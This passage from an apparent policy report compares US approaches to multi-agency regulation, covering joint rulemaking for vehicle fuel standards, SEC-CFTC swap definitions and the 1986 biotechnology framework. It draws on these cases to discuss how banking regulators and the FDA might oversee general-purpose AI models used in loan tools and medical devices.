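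NHTSA then acted alone, and on September 25, 2026 its administrator signed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026). According to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026), NHTSA expects new vehicles to average 34.9 miles per gallon by model year 2031, compared with 50.4 under the earlier standards. That is barely above the 34.1 the agencies had expected for 2016, although buyers have since moved towards larger vehicles, which lowers the average. EPA's part of the original arrangement no longer exists, and manufacturers no longer face a fine for missing NHTSA's standards.

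A group of states including Massachusetts and California has challenged EPA's repeal, and the case was still pending on November 19, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). If the states win and the court restores EPA's standards, carmakers could face a strict greenhouse gas limit alongside a loose fuel economy limit. In 2024 Ford and the industry's main trade group had asked to join a lawsuit in support of EPA's standards, but *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards* (Guillén, 2026) reports that by June 2026 manufacturers were urging the court not to bring them back. They warned of "drastic actions" to comply, including limits on sales of combustion-engine cars.

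California's part of the bargain is also in dispute. In 2025 Congress cancelled three of the state's permissions to set its own vehicle standards, and in June 2026 EPA sent Congress four more to consider cancelling. California is fighting both moves in court, and the Justice Department has sued the state's air regulator.

### Two commissions define a swap

The car agencies chose to work together, but Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC to do so. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress brought swaps under regulation through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but divided them between the two commissions. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. The SEC got "security-based swaps", such as those based on one company's shares or debt, and the CFTC got nearly all the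 others, including those based on an index of 500 companies.

Separate definitions could have left some contracts under both agencies and others under neither. Congress therefore told the commissions to define the main terms jointly within 360 days, by mid-July 2011. If they couldn't agree in time, either could ask the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators led by the Treasury secretary, to decide. Freeman and Rossi think joint policymaking needs an arbiter of this kind when agencies are in serious conflict.

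The SEC approved the product definitions on July 6, 2012 and the CFTC on July 10, about a year late. The CFTC had already written requirements for swap dealers, but dealers could not be sure which contracts counted as swaps until the definitions were final. The first dealers registered with the CFTC at the end of 2012.

The joint rule settled which swaps each commission regulated, but each commission then wrote most of its rules separately. The SEC's dealers did not have to register until late 2021, nearly nine years after the CFTC's. The CFTC generally required details of a trade to be published as soon as technology allowed, while the SEC at first gave traders up to 24 hours. A bank that dealt in both kinds of swap had to register with both commissions and report its trades under two systems.

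The separate rules can also affect margin, the collateral that traders post against possible losses. Suppose a fund has one swap that would lose $8 million if share prices fell sharply and gain $8 million if they rose, and another that would gain $6 million in the fall and lose $6 million in the rise. If the fund has to cover the worst case on each swap separately, it posts $14 million. If it can count them together, a practice called portfolio margining, the most it could lose is $2 million. Regulators have reason to be careful, because the lower figure is reasonable only if the gain on one swap will be available to pay for the loss on the other.

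In June 2026, 16 years after Congress divided the market, the commissions requested public comment on both problems without proposing rules. Newsfile (2026) carried their joint request on reporting rules, and Law360's *SEC, CFTC Seek Input To Align Portfolio Margining Rules* covers the one on margin. The margin request is meant to help the agencies judge whether closer alignment would improve risk management, according to Asset Servicing Times' *CFTC and SEC request comments on portfolio margining frameworks*.

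### Is a joint rule better than an agreement?

A joint rule gives companies a single set of obligations that regulators can enforce. It is also somewhat harder to abandon than an agreement between agencies. Either the FAA or OSHA can leave their agreement on cabin crews with 60 days' notice, whereas EPA took more than six months to repeal its vehicle standards after proposing the repeal, and still has to defend it in court. But neither EPA nor NHTSA could veto the other's later decisions, so each could undo its own half of the joint rule.

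The main drawback of joint rulemaking is the time it takes. The car rule took ten and a half months from the president's announcement, even though the White House was pushing for it and the largest companies had promised not to sue. The swap definitions took almost two years despite a legal deadline. Each additional agency can hold out for changes, and a new president can replace the leaders who made the deal. A memorandum is usually enough for exchanging data. A joint rule makes more sense when companies would otherwise face conflicting duties, or when a gap between two definitions would let them escape both.

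Joint rules may also have lost a little of their legal advantage. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves, so two agencies' agreement about what the law allows now counts for less in court. A thorough joint analysis can still persuade a judge that a policy is reasonable.

### Asking for the same evidence about an AI model

The banking agencies and the FDA could issue a joint rule requiring the same evidence about any general-purpose model inside a loan tool or a medical device. The rule would be binding, unlike the banking agencies' joint guidance on suppliers. It might require test results for common faults, a list of known weaknesses and advance notice of updates. The developer could then prepare one file for everyone instead of answering hundreds of different questionnaires.

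Some of this evidence would serve both industries, as one exhaust test served both car laws. A test of whether the model drops the word "not" from long documents matters to both lenders and doctors. Other evidence would have to stay separate, as the credits for air conditioning did. A test that compares the model's answers when only the surname changes is of little use for judging how it handles chest pain. The agencies would do best to standardise the tests of the model and leave the tests of each product to the regulator that understands that product.

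The rule would still cover only what each agency's own law covers. A bank using the loan tool would have to comply, and so would a company selling a diagnostic device. The hospital's clinical-notes tool might not be covered, because it may not be a medical device. The developer wouldn't be covered either, unless the banking agencies could reach it through the Bank Service Company Act. This gap is the biggest difference from the older cases, because a bank can't retrain another company's model. The carmakers that answered to both EPA and NHTSA could change their cars, and the swap dealers that answered to the SEC or the CFTC could change how they traded.

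If the developer refused to provide the file, the bank and the device maker would have to stop using the model or break the rule. Regulators might then add an exception for information that a customer "cannot reasonably obtain", which would bring back the original gap. If they added no exception, the developer would have to decide whether keeping those customers was worth providing the file. California could influence carmakers because it and its allies made up a large part of the American car market. Banks and device makers, even together, probably have less influence over a big model developer.

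The effect of a joint rule would also depend on what it measured. Suppose regulators set a minimum safety level for finished products only. In the earlier example based on Laufer and colleagues' formulas, a developer had three identical customers, and a minimum of 1.2 for the bank's product alone cut the model's safety from 0.75 to 0.5. If a joint rule set the same minimum for the hospital's product too, the model's safety would fall to about 0.43. The developer would do only enough to keep the bank and the hospital as customers. Both of their products would reach 1.2, but the third customer's product would fall to about 0.68, compared with 1 if there were no rules.

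A minimum safety standard for the model as supplied could avoid this. If banks and hospitals could buy only models that met the standard before anyone built on them, the developer could not leave the safety work to these customers and still sell to them. The agencies would regulate the developer's product through its buyers, without any direct power over the developer. They would still need a reliable way to measure the safety of the model alone. The developer could also offer the safer version only to banks and hospitals, and sell a cheaper one to everyone else.

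The agencies would also have to agree on these terms first. The three banking agencies and the FDA share little law on software, and no obvious arbiter has authority over all four. If they took as long as the SEC and the CFTC did, developers would have replaced their models several times before the rule was ready. The rule would therefore need to specify kinds of evidence rather than scores on particular tests. A court might also strike down the FDA's half of the rule and leave the banking half in force. Banks would then still have to ask for the file, but with less bargaining power than the agencies had planned on.

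## Lead agencies: the US framework for biotechnology

A joint rule needs every agency's consent. A government can instead put one agency in charge, as the United States did for biotechnology in 1986. Genetic engineering was then a new technology with many uses, as general-purpose AI is now. The same methods could produce a crop, a drug or a microbe that killed insects, and different agencies already regulated these products. The White House chose to work with those agencies and their existing laws.

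### A lead for each kind of product

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) explains the choice. A White House working group had concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate, and that using them would protect the public and let companies know their obligations sooner than waiting for Congress would. The group also saw no obvious way to write a single law for products with so little in common.

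The main regulators were the Department of Agriculture (USDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the FDA. Where possible, one agency would handle each use of a product. Where several had a role, a chart named the lead. These are four of its entries:

| Product | Lead or sole agency | Also involved |
|---|---|---|
| Food and food additives | FDA | USDA's food inspectors |
| Plants and animals | USDA's plant and animal health service | USDA's food inspectors; FDA for food uses |
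| Animal drugs | FDA | None |
| Microbes released outdoors as pesticides | EPA | USDA, if the microbe is a plant pest or causes animal disease |

In June 1986, the White House predicted that the policy would ease concerns about overlapping reviews (Reagan Library, 1986). But the lead agency could not overrule the others, because each still had its own statute. A committee of senior officials was supposed to keep the agencies' definitions consistent and their reviews equally rigorous. Hoffmann (1989) notes that the committee was purely advisory and weaker than the board the government had first proposed.

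In a 1987 law review article, Fogelman pointed out that Congress had written none of these laws with biotechnology in mind, and that the agencies' powers overlapped in some places and left gaps in others. Researchers might also seek approval from whichever agency was quickest, since a late approval could make them miss a planting season and wait another year.

### One soybean and three reviews

In August 2026, USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) announced a petition to deregulate an insect-resistant soybean (Bergeson (2026), in *APHIS Requests Comment on Petition to Deregulate Insect-Resistant Soybean*). The soybean resists the caterpillars of certain moths and butterflies (Flynn (2026), in *The Sunday Edition*). A crop of this kind normally goes through all three agencies.

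APHIS is the lead agency, and it asks whether the soybean could be a "plant pest", roughly an organism that injures or infects plants. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) describes the steps. The developer first gets a permit for field trials, or uses a quicker notification procedure if the plant qualifies. The developer then files a petition with evidence that the plant poses no plant pest risk. If APHIS agrees, farmers can grow the soybean without further permission from APHIS.

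If an engineered soybean makes its own insecticide, the EPA treats that substance as a pesticide. The developer has to register it, and the EPA decides whether residues in food are safe. The FDA is responsible for the safety of the food as a whole. Developers usually consult the FDA before selling a new crop, but consultation is voluntary for most engineered plants.

These reviews can fit together badly even when each is competent. In 1998 EPA approved StarLink, an insect-resistant corn, for animal feed but not for people, because it couldn't rule out allergic reactions. Grain companies routinely mix corn from many farms, and in 2000 campaigners found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists later tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that StarLink was the cause. EPA's restriction had depended on farmers and grain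 handlers whom it did not supervise, and the agency afterwards stopped approving crops for feed alone. Similarly, a model developer that tells customers not to use its model for diagnosis depends on them to comply.

### The bluegrass that nobody had to review

APHIS's rules covered an engineered plant if a plant pest had supplied the new gene or helped to insert it, or if the plant was itself a pest. In the 1980s the rules covered most engineered plants, because scientists usually inserted genes with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. The use of a plant pest revealed little about whether the finished plant was dangerous, but it worked as a rough test for genetic engineering until scientists adopted other methods.

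In September 2010 the lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro wrote to APHIS about a Kentucky bluegrass that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Its gene for tolerance came from thale cress, and other genetic material came from rice and corn. None of these is a plant pest, and Scotts had not used a plant pest to insert the genes. APHIS therefore agreed in *Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered for Herbicide Tolerance* (2011) that its rules on engineered organisms did not cover the grass.

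Scotts and Monsanto had also made a glyphosate-tolerant bentgrass, which did have to go through a petition, according to a later APHIS risk assessment. The two grasses had the same useful trait and could cause similar trouble if they spread, since gardeners and farmers could not kill them with glyphosate. The bentgrass had already escaped from test plots. Yet Scotts could run field trials of the bluegrass without a federal permit (Pollack, 2011, *U.S.D.A. Ruling on Bluegrass Stirs Cries of Lax Regulation*).

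The same statute also lets APHIS restrict noxious weeds. In 2002, two campaign groups asked it to list the engineered bluegrass as one. APHIS refused, a court set the refusal aside in 2007, and APHIS refused again on the day of the Scotts decision. APHIS's *Noxious Weed Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered for Herbicide Tolerance* (2011) explains that its new assessment covered ordinary and engineered bluegrass together and found neither harmful enough to list. So a lack of authority only partly explains the gap. APHIS assessed the weed risk, but because it declined to list the grass, it could not set conditions on how Scotts grew it.

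The other two agencies, EPA and FDA, had little reason to step in. In the 2012 letter clearing a second Scotts bluegrass, Gregoire, an APHIS official, warned that EPA and FDA rules might still apply. But EPA regulates glyphosate, not a plant's ability to survive it, and FDA regulates food, which lawn grass is not. Plants had a lead agency under the framework, but there was no rule for who would take over if that agency found that a plant was outside its rules.

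Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists predicted that most engineered organisms would now get "a free regulatory pass" (The Hagstrom Report, *UCS concerned with APHIS decisions on GE bluegrass*, 2011). Scotts cited the bluegrass decision in a letter to APHIS, *Enhanced Turfgrass Quality St. Augustinegrass* (2012), and said it would soon begin trials of another grass made in the same way.

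George, Hornstein and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons for a SECURE Future*, read every public letter in which a developer asked APHIS whether its rules applied. They found 170 inquiries from about a decade. APHIS answered that its rules covered only five of the products and not the other 165. Nineteen inquiries concerned microbes, other non-plants or general methods, which leaves at least 146 about plants that APHIS did not review. By comparison, developers filed 131 full petitions over three decades. Asking was optional, so the true number of unreviewed plants may be higher.

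These plants were not necessarily dangerous. Many had small gene edits that a breeder might have produced by older methods. Most of the inquiries came from universities and small firms, which could rarely afford a full petition. But outsiders often couldn't judge whether a plant was safe, because more than half of the letters had the gene, the trait or the method blacked out as confidential.

### Two agencies with a claim to farm animals

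The 1986 chart gave USDA the lead on "plants and animals" and made the FDA responsible for animal drugs. The FDA later decided that an intentional change to an animal's DNA was itself a kind of animal drug, because it alters how the animal's body works, so a pig with an edited gene fell under both entries.

Farm groups and many animal scientists disliked the FDA's approach, partly because it was slow. The FDA approved its first engineered animal for food, a fast-growing salmon, in 2015, about two decades after the developer first approached the agency. On December 28, 2020, USDA asked for comments on taking over the regulation of most engineered farm animals (APHIS and FSIS, *Regulation of the Movement of Animals Modified or Developed by Genetic Engineering*, 2020). APHIS would check whether an altered animal was more likely to catch or spread disease (SBA Office of Advocacy, *APHIS Seeks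 Comments on Whether to Regulate Movement of Animals*, 2021), and USDA's meat inspectors would judge whether it was safe to eat.

Even some scientists who wanted change had doubts about the details. *Thoughts of public sector animal geneticist* (2020), a blog at the University of California, Davis, pointed out that USDA would review an animal with a single disabled gene, although its new crop rule exempted a plant with the same sort of change.

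Three weeks later the two departments announced a memorandum of understanding on the transfer. USDA would write new rules and then become the "single point of entry" for developers, overseeing an animal from first review to slaughterhouse. The FDA would stop enforcing its approval requirements for these animals and join a review only on an agreed list of health concerns. It would continue to regulate animals altered for other purposes, such as making medicines. When USDA drafted the rules, the FDA would have 15 days to comment, USDA seven days to reply, and the FDA seven more to respond.

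The head of the FDA, Stephen Hahn, refused to sign the memorandum. An assistant secretary at the health department, the FDA's parent agency, signed instead, and the space for the FDA's contact person was blank. Hahn then announced that the agency did not support the memorandum and had "no intention of abdicating our public health mandate" (Agri-Pulse's *New MOU aims to give USDA authority over GE animals*). *HHS, FDA dispute spills out onto Twitter* (Mezher, 2021) quotes a health department spokesperson saying that the department shared Hahn's position but had signed at the White House's direction.

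The memorandum was to take effect only when both agencies had posted it on their websites, so the FDA could presumably have stopped it by not posting it. It also left each agency's legal powers unchanged. The FDA would have kept its power to require approval of an altered pig, and any later commissioner could have started using it again. Only Congress could remove that power, even if the White House chose a new lead agency. A new president took office the next day, and the transfer did not go ahead.

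In April 2024 the agencies signed a different agreement, FDA's *MOU 225-24-010*, which left the FDA in charge. The FDA agreed to tell USDA about new applications, share the relevant data within 30 days and meet USDA's reviewers monthly while a review is open. USDA's food inspectors normally have 120 days to comment. The FDA also agreed to finish each major part of a review within 180 days, though that period can restart if an application is incomplete. The agreement isn't legally binding, but it addresses the complaint about speed more directly than the 2021 plan did, and both agencies' own officials signed it.

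Western Ag Network's *FDA Clarifies Approach to Genomic Alterations in Animals* (2024) described the agreement as settling a years-long debate, but it may not have. In 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, published *Modernizing Animal Biotechnology Regulation*, a paper on reforming the same system.

### The 2020 crop rule and its annulment

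USDA tried to repair the framework for crops by revising its own regulations. It withdrew its first proposal after many commenters found it too burdensome, then met with more than 80 organisations before trying again (APHIS, 2020). The final rule, known as SECURE, came out in May 2020 and was the first complete revision of the regulations since 1987.

Under SECURE, APHIS assessed the plant's properties instead of the method that produced it. The rule exempted plants with some simple gene edits, and plants whose combination of crop, trait and mechanism APHIS had already reviewed. Any other plant with a gene from another species needed at least a first review, whether or not the developer had used a plant pest, so a novel plant could no longer avoid review as the bluegrass had.

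Critics focused on the exemptions, especially because developers could decide for themselves whether they qualified. Yet SECURE might not have been looser overall. When George and colleagues applied it to three decades of earlier petitions and inquiries about plants, 41% would have needed a review and 25% would have been exempt. For the remaining third, the developers had redacted too much to tell. Even if all of these were exempt, the share of regulated plants would have been only slightly lower than under the old system.

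On December 2, 2024, a federal court in California annulled SECURE, holding that APHIS had broken the law on how agencies make rules. The ruling restored the old rules and, as Morrison Foerster's *USDA Seeks Comments on a Future Regulatory Framework for Modified Organisms* notes, the letter-of-inquiry process. APHIS says it can generally answer a letter within 120 days. In one recent reply, it found that a modified soybean fell outside its rules "based on the representations" in the developer's letter. Opponents of engineered crops had brought the case, but the ruling also reopened the gap that had let the bluegrass escape regulation.

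USDA is now considering a much bigger change. In May 2026 it asked whether to keep distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones, and whether its general plant-pest rules could cover both. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the department also planned an interim rule that year. Meanwhile, USDA is working through petitions under the restored rules. It deregulated a blight-tolerant American chestnut in August (Bergeson (2026), *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*) and announced a petition for an engineered corn in November (Bergeson (2026), *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

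### Has the framework worked?

The best argument for the framework is that engineered crops have been grown on a vast scale for three decades without a known disaster. USDA says that in its long experience it has found no materially different plant pest risks from engineered plants than from conventional ones. In 2016 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no good evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe to eat. It is hard to know how much credit the regulators deserve, because the record would look the same if most of these plants had been harmless anyway. The record is also best for the harms the agencies were looking for. Farmers' heavy use of glyphosate on tolerant crops encouraged weeds that glyphosate no longer kills, and dealing with that problem was not wholly the job of either the agency reviewing the plant or the one reviewing the chemical.

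Using existing agencies also meant that people who understood pesticides judged them, and that regulation could begin at once. The framework was flexible enough to cover gene editing, which nobody had foreseen in 1986. The White House revised it in 1992 and again in 2017, after ordering a review in 2015. During that review, the White House acknowledged that the system's complexity made it hard for the public to understand how the agencies assessed safety and for smaller companies to navigate the process.

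In their 2017 report, *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology*, the National Academies judged that the framework could cover a wide range of products, but that the agencies' jurisdictions sometimes left gaps or duplicated work. They also warned that the number and variety of new products could overwhelm the agencies. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) recommended simpler routes to market and better preparation for novel products. Its interest in speed is unsurprising, since it was set up to consider national security and competitiveness. According to its follow-up report, *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), the commission then surveyed companies, academics and officials to work out what Congress should do. Both bodies found problems that assigning lead agencies more clearly would not have solved.

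A lead agency gives developers one place to start and the public one agency to hold responsible. It can also stop two agencies from demanding the same test. But the lead tends to define the problem by its own statute. APHIS asked whether bluegrass was a plant pest or a noxious weed because those were the questions in its statute. Other agencies may also become less vigilant when another is in charge. And if the lead is chosen by product type, agencies may disagree about who should lead when a new product fits two types. DORA avoids that dispute by choosing a critical supplier's lead overseer based on the assets of the supplier's customers, a cruder test but one that is much harder to dispute.

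### Seeds and models

The framework resembles the British and American plans to regulate AI through its uses, and it has lasted forty years. But in biotechnology, the company that engineers a soybean also applies to the regulators. It knows what it changed, it has the duty to show that the plant is safe, and it can go back to the laboratory if the plant fails. American regulators have had trouble deciding which plants to review, but they have rarely had trouble reaching the companies that make them. With the loan tool, the bank deals with the regulator but cannot repair the model.

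After APHIS reviews the soybean, the inserted gene stays essentially the same from one harvest to the next. A general-purpose model may change the week after a regulator tests it, which weakens the case for copying a system in which one review can last for decades. But a developer can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, while nobody could recall the escaped bentgrass. Open-weight models are more like seeds in both respects.

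A company that licenses an engineered trait to others may be a closer parallel to a model developer. Monsanto let many seed companies breed its glyphosate tolerance into their own soybean varieties. APHIS reviewed the original genetic change once, and its decision covered the descendants, so the seed companies didn't need to file their own petitions. This worked because the gene was the same in every variety and plant pest risk depended little on which variety carried it. Some faults in a model, such as dropping the word "not", also depend little on which product uses the model. But whether the model is safe for diagnosing chest pain depends far more on the product around it.

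The bluegrass lesson probably applies best to AI. APHIS's rule relied on a technical feature that most engineered plants happened to share, and it stopped working when developers found another method. If developers learn to get the same abilities with less computation, dangerous models could fall below the EU and state thresholds, just as the bluegrass fell outside the rule. In the EU, the Commission could still designate such models on other grounds. APHIS had a similar power, but only over engineered organisms that it had "reason to believe" were plant pests.

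A chart like the one from 1986 could give the banking agencies the lead on loan tools and the FDA the lead on diagnostic tools, but it would need a separate entry for the model underlying both. Naming a lead agency for the model would achieve little unless that agency had legal power over developers, as the EU's AI Office does. The chart would also need a rule for another case like the bluegrass, in which the lead agency decides that a product is outside its powers. The rule could require the lead agency to notify the others, and each of them to state publicly, by a fixed date, whether it will take responsibility for the product.
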